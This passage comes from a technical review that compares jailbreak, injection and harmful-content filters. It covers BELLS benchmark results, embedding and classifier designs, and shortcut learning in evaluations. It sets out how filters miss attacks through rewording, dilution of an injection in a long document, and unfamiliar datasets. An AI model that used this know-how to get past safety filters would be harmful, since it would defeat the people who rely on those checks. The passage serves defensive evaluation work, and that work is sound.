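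BELLS sorts prompts by how harmful they are (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are direct or adversarial. It has 330 direct prompts at each level of harm, with the harmful ones divided equally among 11 categories such as fraud, malware and privacy. The testers used known jailbreak techniques to turn direct prompts into more than 5,000 adversarial ones.

Only three of the six types count towards the score:

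BELLS score = ¼ × recall on adversarial harmful prompts + ¼ × recall on direct harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate on direct benign prompts)

CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the other types are too ambiguous to have a clear right answer. A question about abortion, for example, counts as borderline. With these weights, a tool that flags either nothing or everything scores 0.5.

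The last three columns below give each tool's rank among all 11. The first uses the published score, the second weights the score's three parts equally, and the third puts 90% of the weight on false positives and 5% on each kind of recall.

| System | Recall, adversarial | Recall, direct | False positive rate | BELLS score | Rank, published | Rank, equal thirds | Rank, 90% on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
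| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

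(The original table seems to have the headings of its two recall columns swapped, since its breakdown by harm category matches the other column. The table above corrects this. The published scores are unaffected because both kinds of recall have the same weight.)

All six general-purpose models outscored all five specialised tools. The best specialised tool, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a general-purpose model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt. LLM Guard missed almost every direct harmful question but still scored 0.70, of which 0.50 came from raising no false alarms.

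LLM Guard and Prompt Guard scan for jailbreaks and injections, not for harmful content as such. CeSIA defends including them by arguing that a real filter has to handle a wide range of threats. The resulting score is a reasonable guide to whether a developer could rely on LLM Guard alone, but a poor measure of how well it detects jailbreaks and injections. If the score ignored direct harmful prompts and gave half the weight to adversarial recall, LLM Guard would rise from ninth place to fourth, with a score of 0.90. Even that score would probably overstate its performance, because it leaves out harmless prompts in adversarial form, many of which LLM Guard flags.

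The right weights depend on the application. A developer whose traffic is nearly all harmless might put 90% of the weight on false positives, in which case LLM Guard and DeepSeek do well and NeMo comes last. A service for which a single miss would be a disaster would put more weight on recall, which helps NeMo. NeMo's exact rank is uncertain because its false positive rate has a margin of error of ±14 points.

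GPT-4 comes first under all of these weightings, but Mariaccia and colleagues also used it for the first round of labelling. They acknowledge that this may have raised its score, even though people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts.

### The 2026 successor

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found that newer specialised models could now match the best general-purpose ones at recognising ordinary harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and flagged none of 300 benign ones. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of the benign ones. Specialised models were also about five times faster. On jailbreaks, general-purpose models still did better overall, partly because specialised ones flagged so many harmless prompts.

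The commercial services performed much worse. Omni-moderation caught 74% of the harmful requests with a false positive rate of 2.3%, and Azure AI Content Safety caught 53% with 1.7%. Lakera Guard caught 90% but flagged 20% of the benign prompts.

The low false positive rates in this test are less reassuring because Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content. WildGuard flagged only 0.3% of their benign prompts but every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's audit. Its makers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts, so a developer who used it on a forum could get a far higher false positive rate than in BELLS-O.

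The successor, CeSIA's *BELLS O*, has a leaderboard that gives equal weight to recall, false positives, speed and cost by default, but users can change the weights.

### Long texts and conversations

There is little evidence on longer texts. All five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit were more accurate on Civil Comments than on the shorter posts in HateXplain, and the auditors suggest that the extra length helped. But those comments average only 48 words. OpenAI advised developers to split long texts into chunks of less than 2,000 characters, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that it didn't say what to do when one chunk is flagged and the next is not.

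Neither BELLS nor BELLS-O tests multi-turn conversations, and GuardBench's conversations have only one turn each. Chatbots need multi-turn tests because a message like "I'll do it tonight" can be harmless or alarming depending on what came before.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Mozilla has written rules for recording test results in its any-guardrail library, which covers many of these tools. According to Mozilla's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they use the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. The library never ranks scores together if they differ in any of these. It shows a missing score as a dash, not a zero.

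The mapping of labels affects Azure's results in BELLS-O, which includes several kinds of harm that Azure's four categories don't clearly cover:

| Type of harm | Omni-moderation, recall | Azure AI Content Safety, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 76% | 90% |
| Sexual content | 68% | 93% |
| Self-harm | 87% | 90% |
| Physical harm | 95% | 74% |
| Hacking and malware | 90% | 7% |
| Privacy | 46% | 13% |
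| Scams and manipulation | 38% | 26% |

On the first four rows, which roughly match Azure's categories, Azure averages 87% and omni-moderation 82%. Over the whole benchmark, Azure is 21 points behind omni-moderation. A developer who only needs those four categories could choose the wrong service by looking at the overall figure. The difference on those categories is small, though, and Azure's results come from a single run with 100 prompts per category.

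Even when the categories match, people disagree about the labels. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the hateful posts that OpenAI's service had supposedly missed, and judged that 12% weren't hateful and were unsure about another 18%. Of its supposed false alarms, they judged that 10% were hateful and were unsure about 13%. The two readers also disagreed with each other at times, with a kappa of about 0.6. A difference of a few points between two services may therefore be due more to the labels than to the services' accuracy.

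Thresholds can matter more than the choice of model. Perspective had a fairly good AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, but it missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall in BELLS-O drops from 94.9% to 82.3% if its "controversial" label counts as safe, which would move it from first place to 17th out of 24. *Aetheria* (2025), which presents a rival moderation system, counted anything above Azure's "safe" grade as harmful, a cut-off its testers chose by experiment. Microsoft's default for the models it hosts is more lenient.

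Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers much more help with thresholds. Google instead tells customers in its documentation that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", which leaves customers to do the testing themselves.

General-purpose models have no built-in threshold, but their results depend on the prompt. Waibl and colleagues gave every model the same short prompt. In a separate trial, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

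Mozilla's records also mark contamination, where a tool's training data included the test data. Their example is a prompt-injection classifier from deepset, which scores 0.91 on a dataset that deepset used to train it. Contamination can also be indirect. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. The testers had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and they suspected that the small model was picking up on that model's style. After they had a model from outside the test paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

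Perspective's results may have a similar weakness. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data, and Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published. On the other three datasets, they measured AUCs between 0.70 and 0.83.

Mozilla's five conditions don't cover changes to the service. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but OpenAI then replaced its model within weeks of the final experiment. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw didn't disclose the dates of their models. Several later studies, including BELLS-O and one by Chance and Chang, tested "omni-moderation-latest", OpenAI's name for whichever version is current, so anyone who repeats those tests may be testing a different model.

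## Embedding filters: how they work and how they score in their makers' tests

Developers can use an embedding model to build their own filter for jailbreaks or injections, either by comparing prompts with stored attacks or by training a small classifier on the embeddings. Most published scores come from the people who built the filters.

### Comparing a prompt with stored attacks

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how an embedding filter works. The developer collects known attacks from public repositories, research datasets and red-team exercises, in which testers try to break a system. An embedding model converts each attack into a list of numbers, and a database stores the lists. The same model converts each new prompt, and the filter flags the prompt if its list is close enough to that of a stored attack.

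The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow (a vector) and depends on the angle between two arrows:

similarity(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The similarity of two vectors is a fraction. The top is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

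Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the database holds attack A, (2, 1, 2), and attack B, (1, −2, 2), and the threshold is 0.8. Both vectors have length 3, as do the two new prompts:

| New prompt | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0/9 = 0 | flagged |
| (−1, 2, 2) | 4/9 = 0.44 | −1/9 = −0.11 | passed |

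The first prompt might be a reworded version of attack A, which a search for A's exact words would miss. But the filter would probably miss an attack unlike any in its database, and it could flag a harmless question that quotes attack A because their embeddings are close.

The filter scores a prompt by its highest similarity to any stored attack, so adding attacks can raise the score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a bigger database catches more attacks and flags more harmless prompts. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a database of 13,811 English attacks. In one test, with a quarter of them stored, the filter caught 94.8% of the English attacks and flagged 63.2% of the harmless prompts. Storing all of them raised those rates to 98.1% and 80.1%.

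No application could tolerate that many false alarms. When the testers limited the false positive rate to about 1%, recall on English prompts depended heavily on the dataset:

| Test data | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the dataset that supplied the stored attacks | 0.83 | 25.6% |
| A second injection dataset, with mostly templated attacks | 0.99 | 91.9% |
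| JailbreakBench, with more varied harmful requests | 0.62 or 0.72 (the paper gives both) | 23.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, with many kinds of unsafe content | 0.62 | 3.3% |

The filter did well only on the templated attacks, and it still caught 78.5% to 87.7% of them after machine translation into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* lists working across languages as an advantage of this design, and these results support that for attacks that follow a familiar pattern. The filter did poorly on Aegis partly because a plain harmful request needn't resemble a stored jailbreak. That doesn't explain the poor result in the first row, where the stored attacks and the test prompts came from the same collection.

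Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models and counted successful jailbreaks. On the first dataset the number fell by 96% on average, which seems inconsistent with a recall of about 25%. The detailed results suggest that this test used a much looser threshold. In one run, with attacks translated into Russian, five attacks succeeded, which was 62.5% of those that passed the filter, so the filter let through only eight of 500. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught just 22.2% of the Russian attacks, so the 96% reduction almost certainly came with a false positive rate far above 1%.

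Rewording also weakens a similarity filter, though perhaps less than it seems. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), 16.1% of 1,440 known jailbreaks passed the similarity check after rewording, but only 1.4% also passed a second check and worked on the model.

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) compares a prompt with a clean version of the same prompt and treats a large difference in meaning as a sign of injection. This needs no database of attacks. A test set can supply the clean version, but an application that has just fetched an unfamiliar web page usually has nothing to compare it with.

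### Training a classifier on the embeddings

A classifier learns from both attacks and harmless prompts, unlike a similarity filter that stores only attacks. The embedding model stays frozen, meaning its internal settings don't change, while a much smaller program learns which regions of the embedding space contain attacks.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest choices, multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

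*z* = **w** · **x** + *b*, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose training has produced the weights (4, 1, −2) and a constant of −1. After scaling to length 1, the first prompt in the example above is about (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), which gives *z* = 1.67 and a score of 0.84. The second gets *z* = −3 and a score of 0.05.

A random forest can learn more complicated boundaries. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the 14th number is above 0.2. Each tree trains on a random sample of the examples and chooses its tests from random subsets of the numbers, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest combines their classifications, and the share of trees that classify the input as an attack can serve as its score.

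These classifiers add little delay. In Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues' *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the embedding step took 35 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and logistic regression took less than 3 milliseconds more. Retraining them also takes little computation. A similarity filter is even easier to update, because a developer can add a new attack to the database without training.

### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

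Meta's Prompt Guard and the DeBERTa classifier from the security company ProtectAI both start from an encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors but doesn't generate text. Their developers train the encoder together with a final classification layer instead of freezing it. This changes the encoder's weights, so it can learn to represent distinctions that matter for attacks and that a general-purpose embedding might blur. One of the first public injection classifiers, which the software company deepset released with its guide *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa.

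The choice of encoder matters too, but the best one depends on the measure. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 of about 0.95 on familiar data, averaged over the classes, which was slightly higher than DeBERTa's. But DeBERTa caught substantially more attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, which made it the better filter for a busy service.

Whether fine-tuning beats a frozen embedding is harder to say, because the early comparisons used data that favoured the new filters.

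### An early test on 467,057 prompts

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, combined six public datasets. After they removed duplicates, they had 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% carried the label "malicious". They embedded every prompt with three models, trained classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Random forests did best with all three:

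| Embedding model | Numbers per embedding | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.867 | 0.764 |
| GTE-large | 1,024 | 0.851 | 0.731 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.851 | 0.730 |

The forest's reported F1 of 0.867 and AUC of 0.764 can't both describe how well it found malicious prompts. If the reported recall of 87.0% and precision of 86.7% were for malicious prompts, the false positive rate would have to be about 4.1%. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and recall never falls as that rate rises. Recall would therefore be at least 87% at every false positive rate from 4.1% to 100%, and the AUC would be at least 0.87 × 0.959 = 0.83, which is higher than the reported 0.764.

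The figures do fit together if Ayub and Majumdar calculated AUC from the forest's yes-or-no verdicts and averaged recall over both classes, weighted by size. With only yes-or-no verdicts, AUC is the mean of two shares: the malicious prompts that the forest caught (*r*) and the harmless prompts that it passed (*h*). That gives two equations:

(*r* + *h*) / 2 = 0.764

0.235*r* + 0.765*h* = 0.870

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.56 and *h* ≈ 0.96. Averaging precision in the same way then gives 0.866, almost exactly the published figure. So the forest probably caught only about 56% of the malicious prompts, with an F1 of about 0.67 for that class. This is an inference, because the paper gives the ordinary formulas for precision and recall, with no mention of averaging.

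The comparison with ready-made classifiers has a similar problem, because the F1 scores of 0.868 for the forest and 0.860 for deepset's model may measure different things. ProtectAI's newer DeBERTa model has a recall of 0.991, a precision of 0.758 and an AUC of 0.511, and deepset's has almost the same scores. Both AUCs are close to chance, and the precision is close to the share of harmless prompts in the data (76.5%). A classifier that gave nearly every prompt the same label would get such scores if the calculation treated the harmless prompts as the ones to find.

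The labels are an even bigger concern. About 97% of the prompts that Ayub and Majumdar collected came from a repackaged version of the data from HackAPrompt, a competition in which contestants tried to make a model ignore its task and print a set phrase (*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023). HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) describes the repackaged set as mostly malicious, with unreliable labels, and advises against using it for evaluation. HiddenLayer develops a competing classifier, but if its description is accurate, it is unclear why only 23.5% of the combined data is labeled malicious.

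The labels may record whether an attack worked. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) describes labels of this kind in a related HackAPrompt dataset, and Ayub and Majumdar say they study prompts that lead to successful injections. If so, their "harmless" class contains many failed attacks, and the forest had to predict which attempts would succeed against the models of 2023. A useful filter should also flag failed attempts, because they may succeed against another model. Neither the 0.867 nor the 56% measures how well the forest would separate attacks from ordinary requests.

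### Jailbreaks, familiar and unfamiliar

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, NVIDIA researchers Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) compared vector search with trained classifiers. They used 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and held back a fifth for testing. Most of the jailbreaks came from a collection of prompts shared online, and a small number were attacks that the scanner garak generated.

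Their vector search stored both harmless prompts and jailbreaks, and classified each new prompt by a vote among the stored prompts nearest to it. Using only the nearest neighbour gave an F1 of 0.79, and using the nearest ten gave 0.75. A small neural network on the same embeddings reached 0.82. The best result, 0.83, came from a random forest on embeddings from another model, Snowflake. The forest missed more jailbreaks than nearest-neighbour search did (21.9% against 12.0%) but flagged far fewer harmless prompts (0.9% against 3.1%). The difference in harmless prompts flagged would matter more in live traffic, where jailbreaks are much rarer than in this test.

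Galinkin and Sablotny then ran the forest and Meta's first Prompt Guard on two more datasets:

| Test data | Filter | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | Random forest | 0.83 | 78.1% | 0.9% |
| | Prompt Guard | 0.45 | 87.8% | 19.7% |
| JailbreakHub | Random forest | 0.96 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| | Prompt Guard | 0.30 | 95.5% | 50.7% |
| ToxicChat | Random forest | 0.28 | 18.7% | 0.2% |
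| | Prompt Guard | 0.53 | 81.3% | 2.0% |

Oddly, the forest did much better on JailbreakHub than on held-out prompts from its own data. Galinkin and Sablotny call JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three sets and use it as their main evidence. But they cite the same paper, by Shen and colleagues, as the source of both JailbreakHub and the largest part of their training data, and they don't report removing prompts that appear in both.

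The published error rates suggest that JailbreakHub overlapped with the training data. All the miss rates on JailbreakHub correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 666 jailbreaks, and one of the smaller training datasets also contains exactly 666. If these are largely the same prompts, four fifths of them would have been in the training data, where the forest could have learned them almost perfectly. If it missed 21.9% of the remaining fifth, as it did on its own test set, it would miss 29 in total, which is the number the published rate implies. The match could be a coincidence. A second random forest, built on different embeddings, missed only two of the 666, though it also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. Still, the 0.96 is weak evidence of how the first forest handles new jailbreaks.

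ToxicChat is a better test of that because it comes from a different source. The forest missed 81% of the labelled jailbreaks there, which is consistent with 74 misses out of 91. The sample is small, and Galinkin and Sablotny say that a few of the labels are wrong, but a few bad labels can't account for 74 misses. The forest raised so few false alarms on this dataset that it could have used a lower threshold, but a developer would need labelled traffic of the same kind to find out how much lower.

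Galinkin and Sablotny conclude that a general embedding model with a classifier on top works better than fine-tuning the whole encoder. Their data can't show this, because they trained their random forest on prompts from the same collection as the first test and probably the second, while Meta trained Prompt Guard on other data. Prompt Guard did better on ToxicChat. They also don't say whether they counted Prompt Guard's injection label, which Meta didn't intend for users' messages. Counting it would add false alarms.

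They also conclude that general-purpose models are poor at this task, but one of the figures behind that conclusion must be wrong. They report an F1 of 0.24 for GPT-3.5 on their test set, while the miss rate of 16.9% and false positive rate of 3.1% they also report would give an F1 of about 0.78, close to the forest's.

### A fast local filter

Ahmed and colleagues built Reflex-Guard for applications that can't wait for a large safety model or send their users' prompts to an outside service. It combines a small embedding model of 33 million parameters with a choice of seven classifiers. With logistic regression, a complete check took 53 milliseconds on average, although the slowest 1% of requests took more than 300 milliseconds. The paper gives 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2.

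The most accurate classifier had a recall of 95.9%, a precision of 95.2% and an AUC of 0.990. The harmful test prompts came from three collections that the team hadn't used in training, which makes this a harder test than a random split. But every harmless prompt, in both training and testing, came from one source that supplied no harmful ones, so the classifier could have done well partly by recognising that source's style. Also, 800 of the 2,568 harmful test prompts were in Bengali, and the embedding model is for English. If the harmless prompts were all in English, the classifier could have identified those 800 by their unfamiliar script alone.

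Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 prompts from one family of attacks at its default threshold of 0.25, and all of them at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues say the lower threshold caused no false alarms because none of their 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. If so, the classifier would also have flagged no harmless prompts at 0.25, and its precision there would have been 100%, but they report 95.2%. The two results can't both hold for the same classifier and prompts, so developers can't assume that the lower threshold causes no false alarms.

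### Contrastive prototypes

Newer work combines the two designs by first reshaping the embedding space and then measuring distances in it. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tune a general embedding model on pairs of prompts. This training, called contrastive learning, moves the embeddings of two harmful or two harmless prompts closer together and those of a harmful and a harmless prompt further apart.

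The program then sorts the harmful examples into between four and 12 clusters and does the same with the harmless ones. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. For a new prompt, the filter measures the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and to the nearest harmless one, *d*ᵦ, where distance is one minus cosine similarity. The score is

e^(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / (e^(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + e^(−*d*ᵦ/*T*))

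*T* controls how sharply the score responds to a difference in distance. If a prompt is 0.2 from the nearest harmful prototype and 0.6 from the nearest harmless one, and *T* is 0.1, the score is 0.98. Closeness to harmless examples lowers the score, which isn't possible with a database that contains only attacks.

Qiu and Li compared the prototypes with logistic regression on the same fine-tuned embeddings. They also tested each filter, without adjusting it, on three datasets other than the one it was built on, which gave 12 transfers.

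| | Logistic regression | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, WildGuardMix | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy, WildJailbreak | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy, BeaverTails | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| Average over 12 transfers: accuracy | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 74.0% |
| False positive rate | 47.3% | 32.6% |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.769 |

On familiar data the prototypes were slightly less accurate, but they needed 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples because logistic regression required a separate training set. On unfamiliar data the AUCs are nearly equal, so the prototypes ranked prompts hardly any better, although Qiu and Li describe them as more robust. They mainly raised fewer false alarms and missed more harmful prompts, a balance that a higher threshold for logistic regression might also have achieved. Both filters flagged about a third or more of the harmless prompts after a transfer, and some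 of the best transfers were between two datasets that share prompts. Some of the loss in performance also comes from differences in labelling, since BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer and the other datasets label only what the user wrote.

Fine-tuning produced the clearer gain, raising the accuracy of the prototypes by 9 to 18 percentage points and that of logistic regression by about 4 to 13. This is better evidence on frozen embeddings than Galinkin and Sablotny's comparison, because Qiu and Li changed the encoder and kept the test the same. It suggests that a frozen general-purpose embedding omits or blurs a lot of information that matters for safety, at least when the developer has labelled data like the traffic the filter will screen.

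Qiu and Li's filters also beat Llama Guard 3-8B on all four datasets, by 9 to 24 percentage points of accuracy. They adapted their filters to each dataset but used Llama Guard as released, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of adaptation than for the design.

### What an embedding can lose

Like any filter that receives only the text, an embedding filter can't detect whether an instruction came from the user or a web page, because the same sentence produces the same embedding however good the model is. A developer can work around this limitation by also giving the filter the source of each text, or by setting different thresholds for user messages and web pages.

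Embedding the user's request and the document together preserves some information about position, but a classifier may then use position as a shortcut. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) presents a dataset that prevents this by placing malicious and benign instructions both inside a quoted document and after it. By the published counts, guessing from position alone would be right only 54% of the time. The labels depend on an instruction's purpose, so a request to reveal the system prompt is malicious wherever it appears. This suits instructions that are suspicious in themselves, but it doesn't help with ones that look harmless, like the planted line in the apartment listing.

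A short instruction can also disappear in a long document. An encoder first produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and many embedding models then average them, a step called mean pooling:

**e** = (**h**₁ + **h**₂ + … + **h**ₙ) / *n*

Ahmed and colleagues say this averaging reduces the effect of meaningless characters in some attacks, but it should dilute an injected sentence in the same way. Suppose every token in a 20-token injection has the vector (1, 0) and every token in the surrounding document has the vector (0, 1). On its own, the injection has a similarity of 1 to a stored copy of itself. The similarity falls to 0.71 with 20 tokens of surrounding text and to 0.11 with 180. Real token vectors depend on their neighbours, so the decline won't be this regular. Alanova and colleagues say the effect of input length still needs study.

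Splitting a document into pieces and checking each one is the obvious remedy, but every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 pieces.

Splitting may be necessary anyway, because every embedding model has a maximum length. Of the four that Galinkin and Sablotny used, two accept 512 tokens, which is less than a page of dense English text, one accepts 4,096 and one accepts 8,192. If the software cuts off text beyond the limit, the filter checks only the beginning of the document. The limit made little difference in their test, where random forests using embeddings from a 512-token model and the 8,192-token model had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.83. But they tested on prompts, and the problem is more likely with reports and web pages.

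A filter that embeds each message separately also loses the earlier conversation. Qiu and Li tested this on 896 conversations, counting a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered the filter. When the prototypes scored only the current message, they flagged 51% of the harmless conversations and missed 6% of the harmful ones. When they scored all the user's messages so far, those figures fell to 22% and 4%, but the filter still flagged 45% of the harmless conversations that contained harmful-sounding words. The threshold mattered even more than the history. Logistic regression, with a threshold chosen on complete prompts, flagged every conversation.

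## Prompt classifiers on unfamiliar attacks and harmless look-alikes

A prompt classifier can do well in a test by recognising where the prompts came from, as Reflex-Guard may have done. For example, a classifier whose harmless training examples were all business emails might let through an attack hidden in an email.

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this problem inflates test scores. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract secrets, along with harmless emails, questions and instructions. The classifiers were mostly logistic regressions on a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a prompt.

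In ordinary cross-validation, a tester splits all the prompts at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this with each part in turn, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one. Fomin did this 17 times, after merging one very small dataset into a similar one.

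With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was wholly unseen. A random attack therefore scored below a random harmless prompt about 4 times in 1,000 in cross-validation and about 88 times in 1,000 on unseen datasets. The drop did not appear on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, where the AUC was 0.997, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

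| Dataset | Accuracy, rest of dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

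The false positive rate on the Enron emails, all of which are harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps may be due to sampling.

Three other language models showed gaps of 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points in AUC, although all three scored above 0.99 in cross-validation. Results on a single dataset could differ even more between models. On one set of injections planted in tool results, the classifier caught 98.9% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none with activations from Qwen-3.5-2B, a difference that could not be predicted from the cross-validation scores.

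Some of the loss comes from thresholds. The best threshold was 0.01 on some unseen datasets and 0.73 on another, and the overall AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers that may not use the same scale. But the classifiers also ranked prompts badly within some datasets. Neither problem affects the AUC for a single dataset, which ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, code and tables.

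Even this test can be too easy if another dataset resembles the one removed. When Fomin removed both collections of harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Removing all the jailbreak datasets or all the indirect injection datasets together made little further difference.

### How a classifier learns the dataset

Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. To test whether the source was recognisable, Fomin trained another classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using a processed version of them, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets.

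The processed version came from a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, called a feature, ideally represents one concept, such as roleplay. Fomin removed each dataset in turn, retrained the logistic regression and checked how much of each feature's weight remained:

retention of feature *j* = the smallest value, over all removed datasets *i*, of *w*ⱼ(without *i*) / *w*ⱼ(all datasets)

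If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and falls to 0.4 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B and 44% with Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it was 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Some shortcuts only indicate a prompt's source, as email formatting does for Enron. Others are harder to spot because, like useful features, they are much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts. One of these lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

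Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, changing accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that information about the dataset overlaps with information about attacks.

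These results apply to embedding filters only by analogy, because those filters don't use a chat model's internal activations. They may use the same kind of shortcut, since text embeddings in the study were also more alike within a dataset than between datasets (an average similarity of 0.635 against 0.545). But Fomin didn't train a classifier on those embeddings.

The evidence is more direct for classifiers that read the text itself. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports 100% accuracy on a random split of its data. With the same training settings, accuracy fell to 75.5% when the training data left out three types of attack. The prompts came from shared templates, and in the random split 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

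### Released classifiers on the same data

Fomin also ran four released classifiers on the collection. The last column gives the results for Fomin's own classifier, tested on unseen datasets with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ProtectAI | deepset | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 73.6% | 96.6% | 71.2% |
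| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 66.7% |
| Attempts to extract a password caught | 100% | 15.2% | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% | 6.8% |

ProtectAI's classifier is meant to detect injections, so its 0% detection rate on plain harmful requests is expected. Missing 92% of indirect injections is a more serious weakness. deepset's classifier caught nearly everything, but it also flagged most of the harmless prompts.

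The three scores of 100% probably overstate how well the classifiers detect attempts to extract a password. All these prompts included the same system prompt, which told the model never to reveal a secret password. A classifier that reacted to that wording would flag them all, whatever the user wrote.

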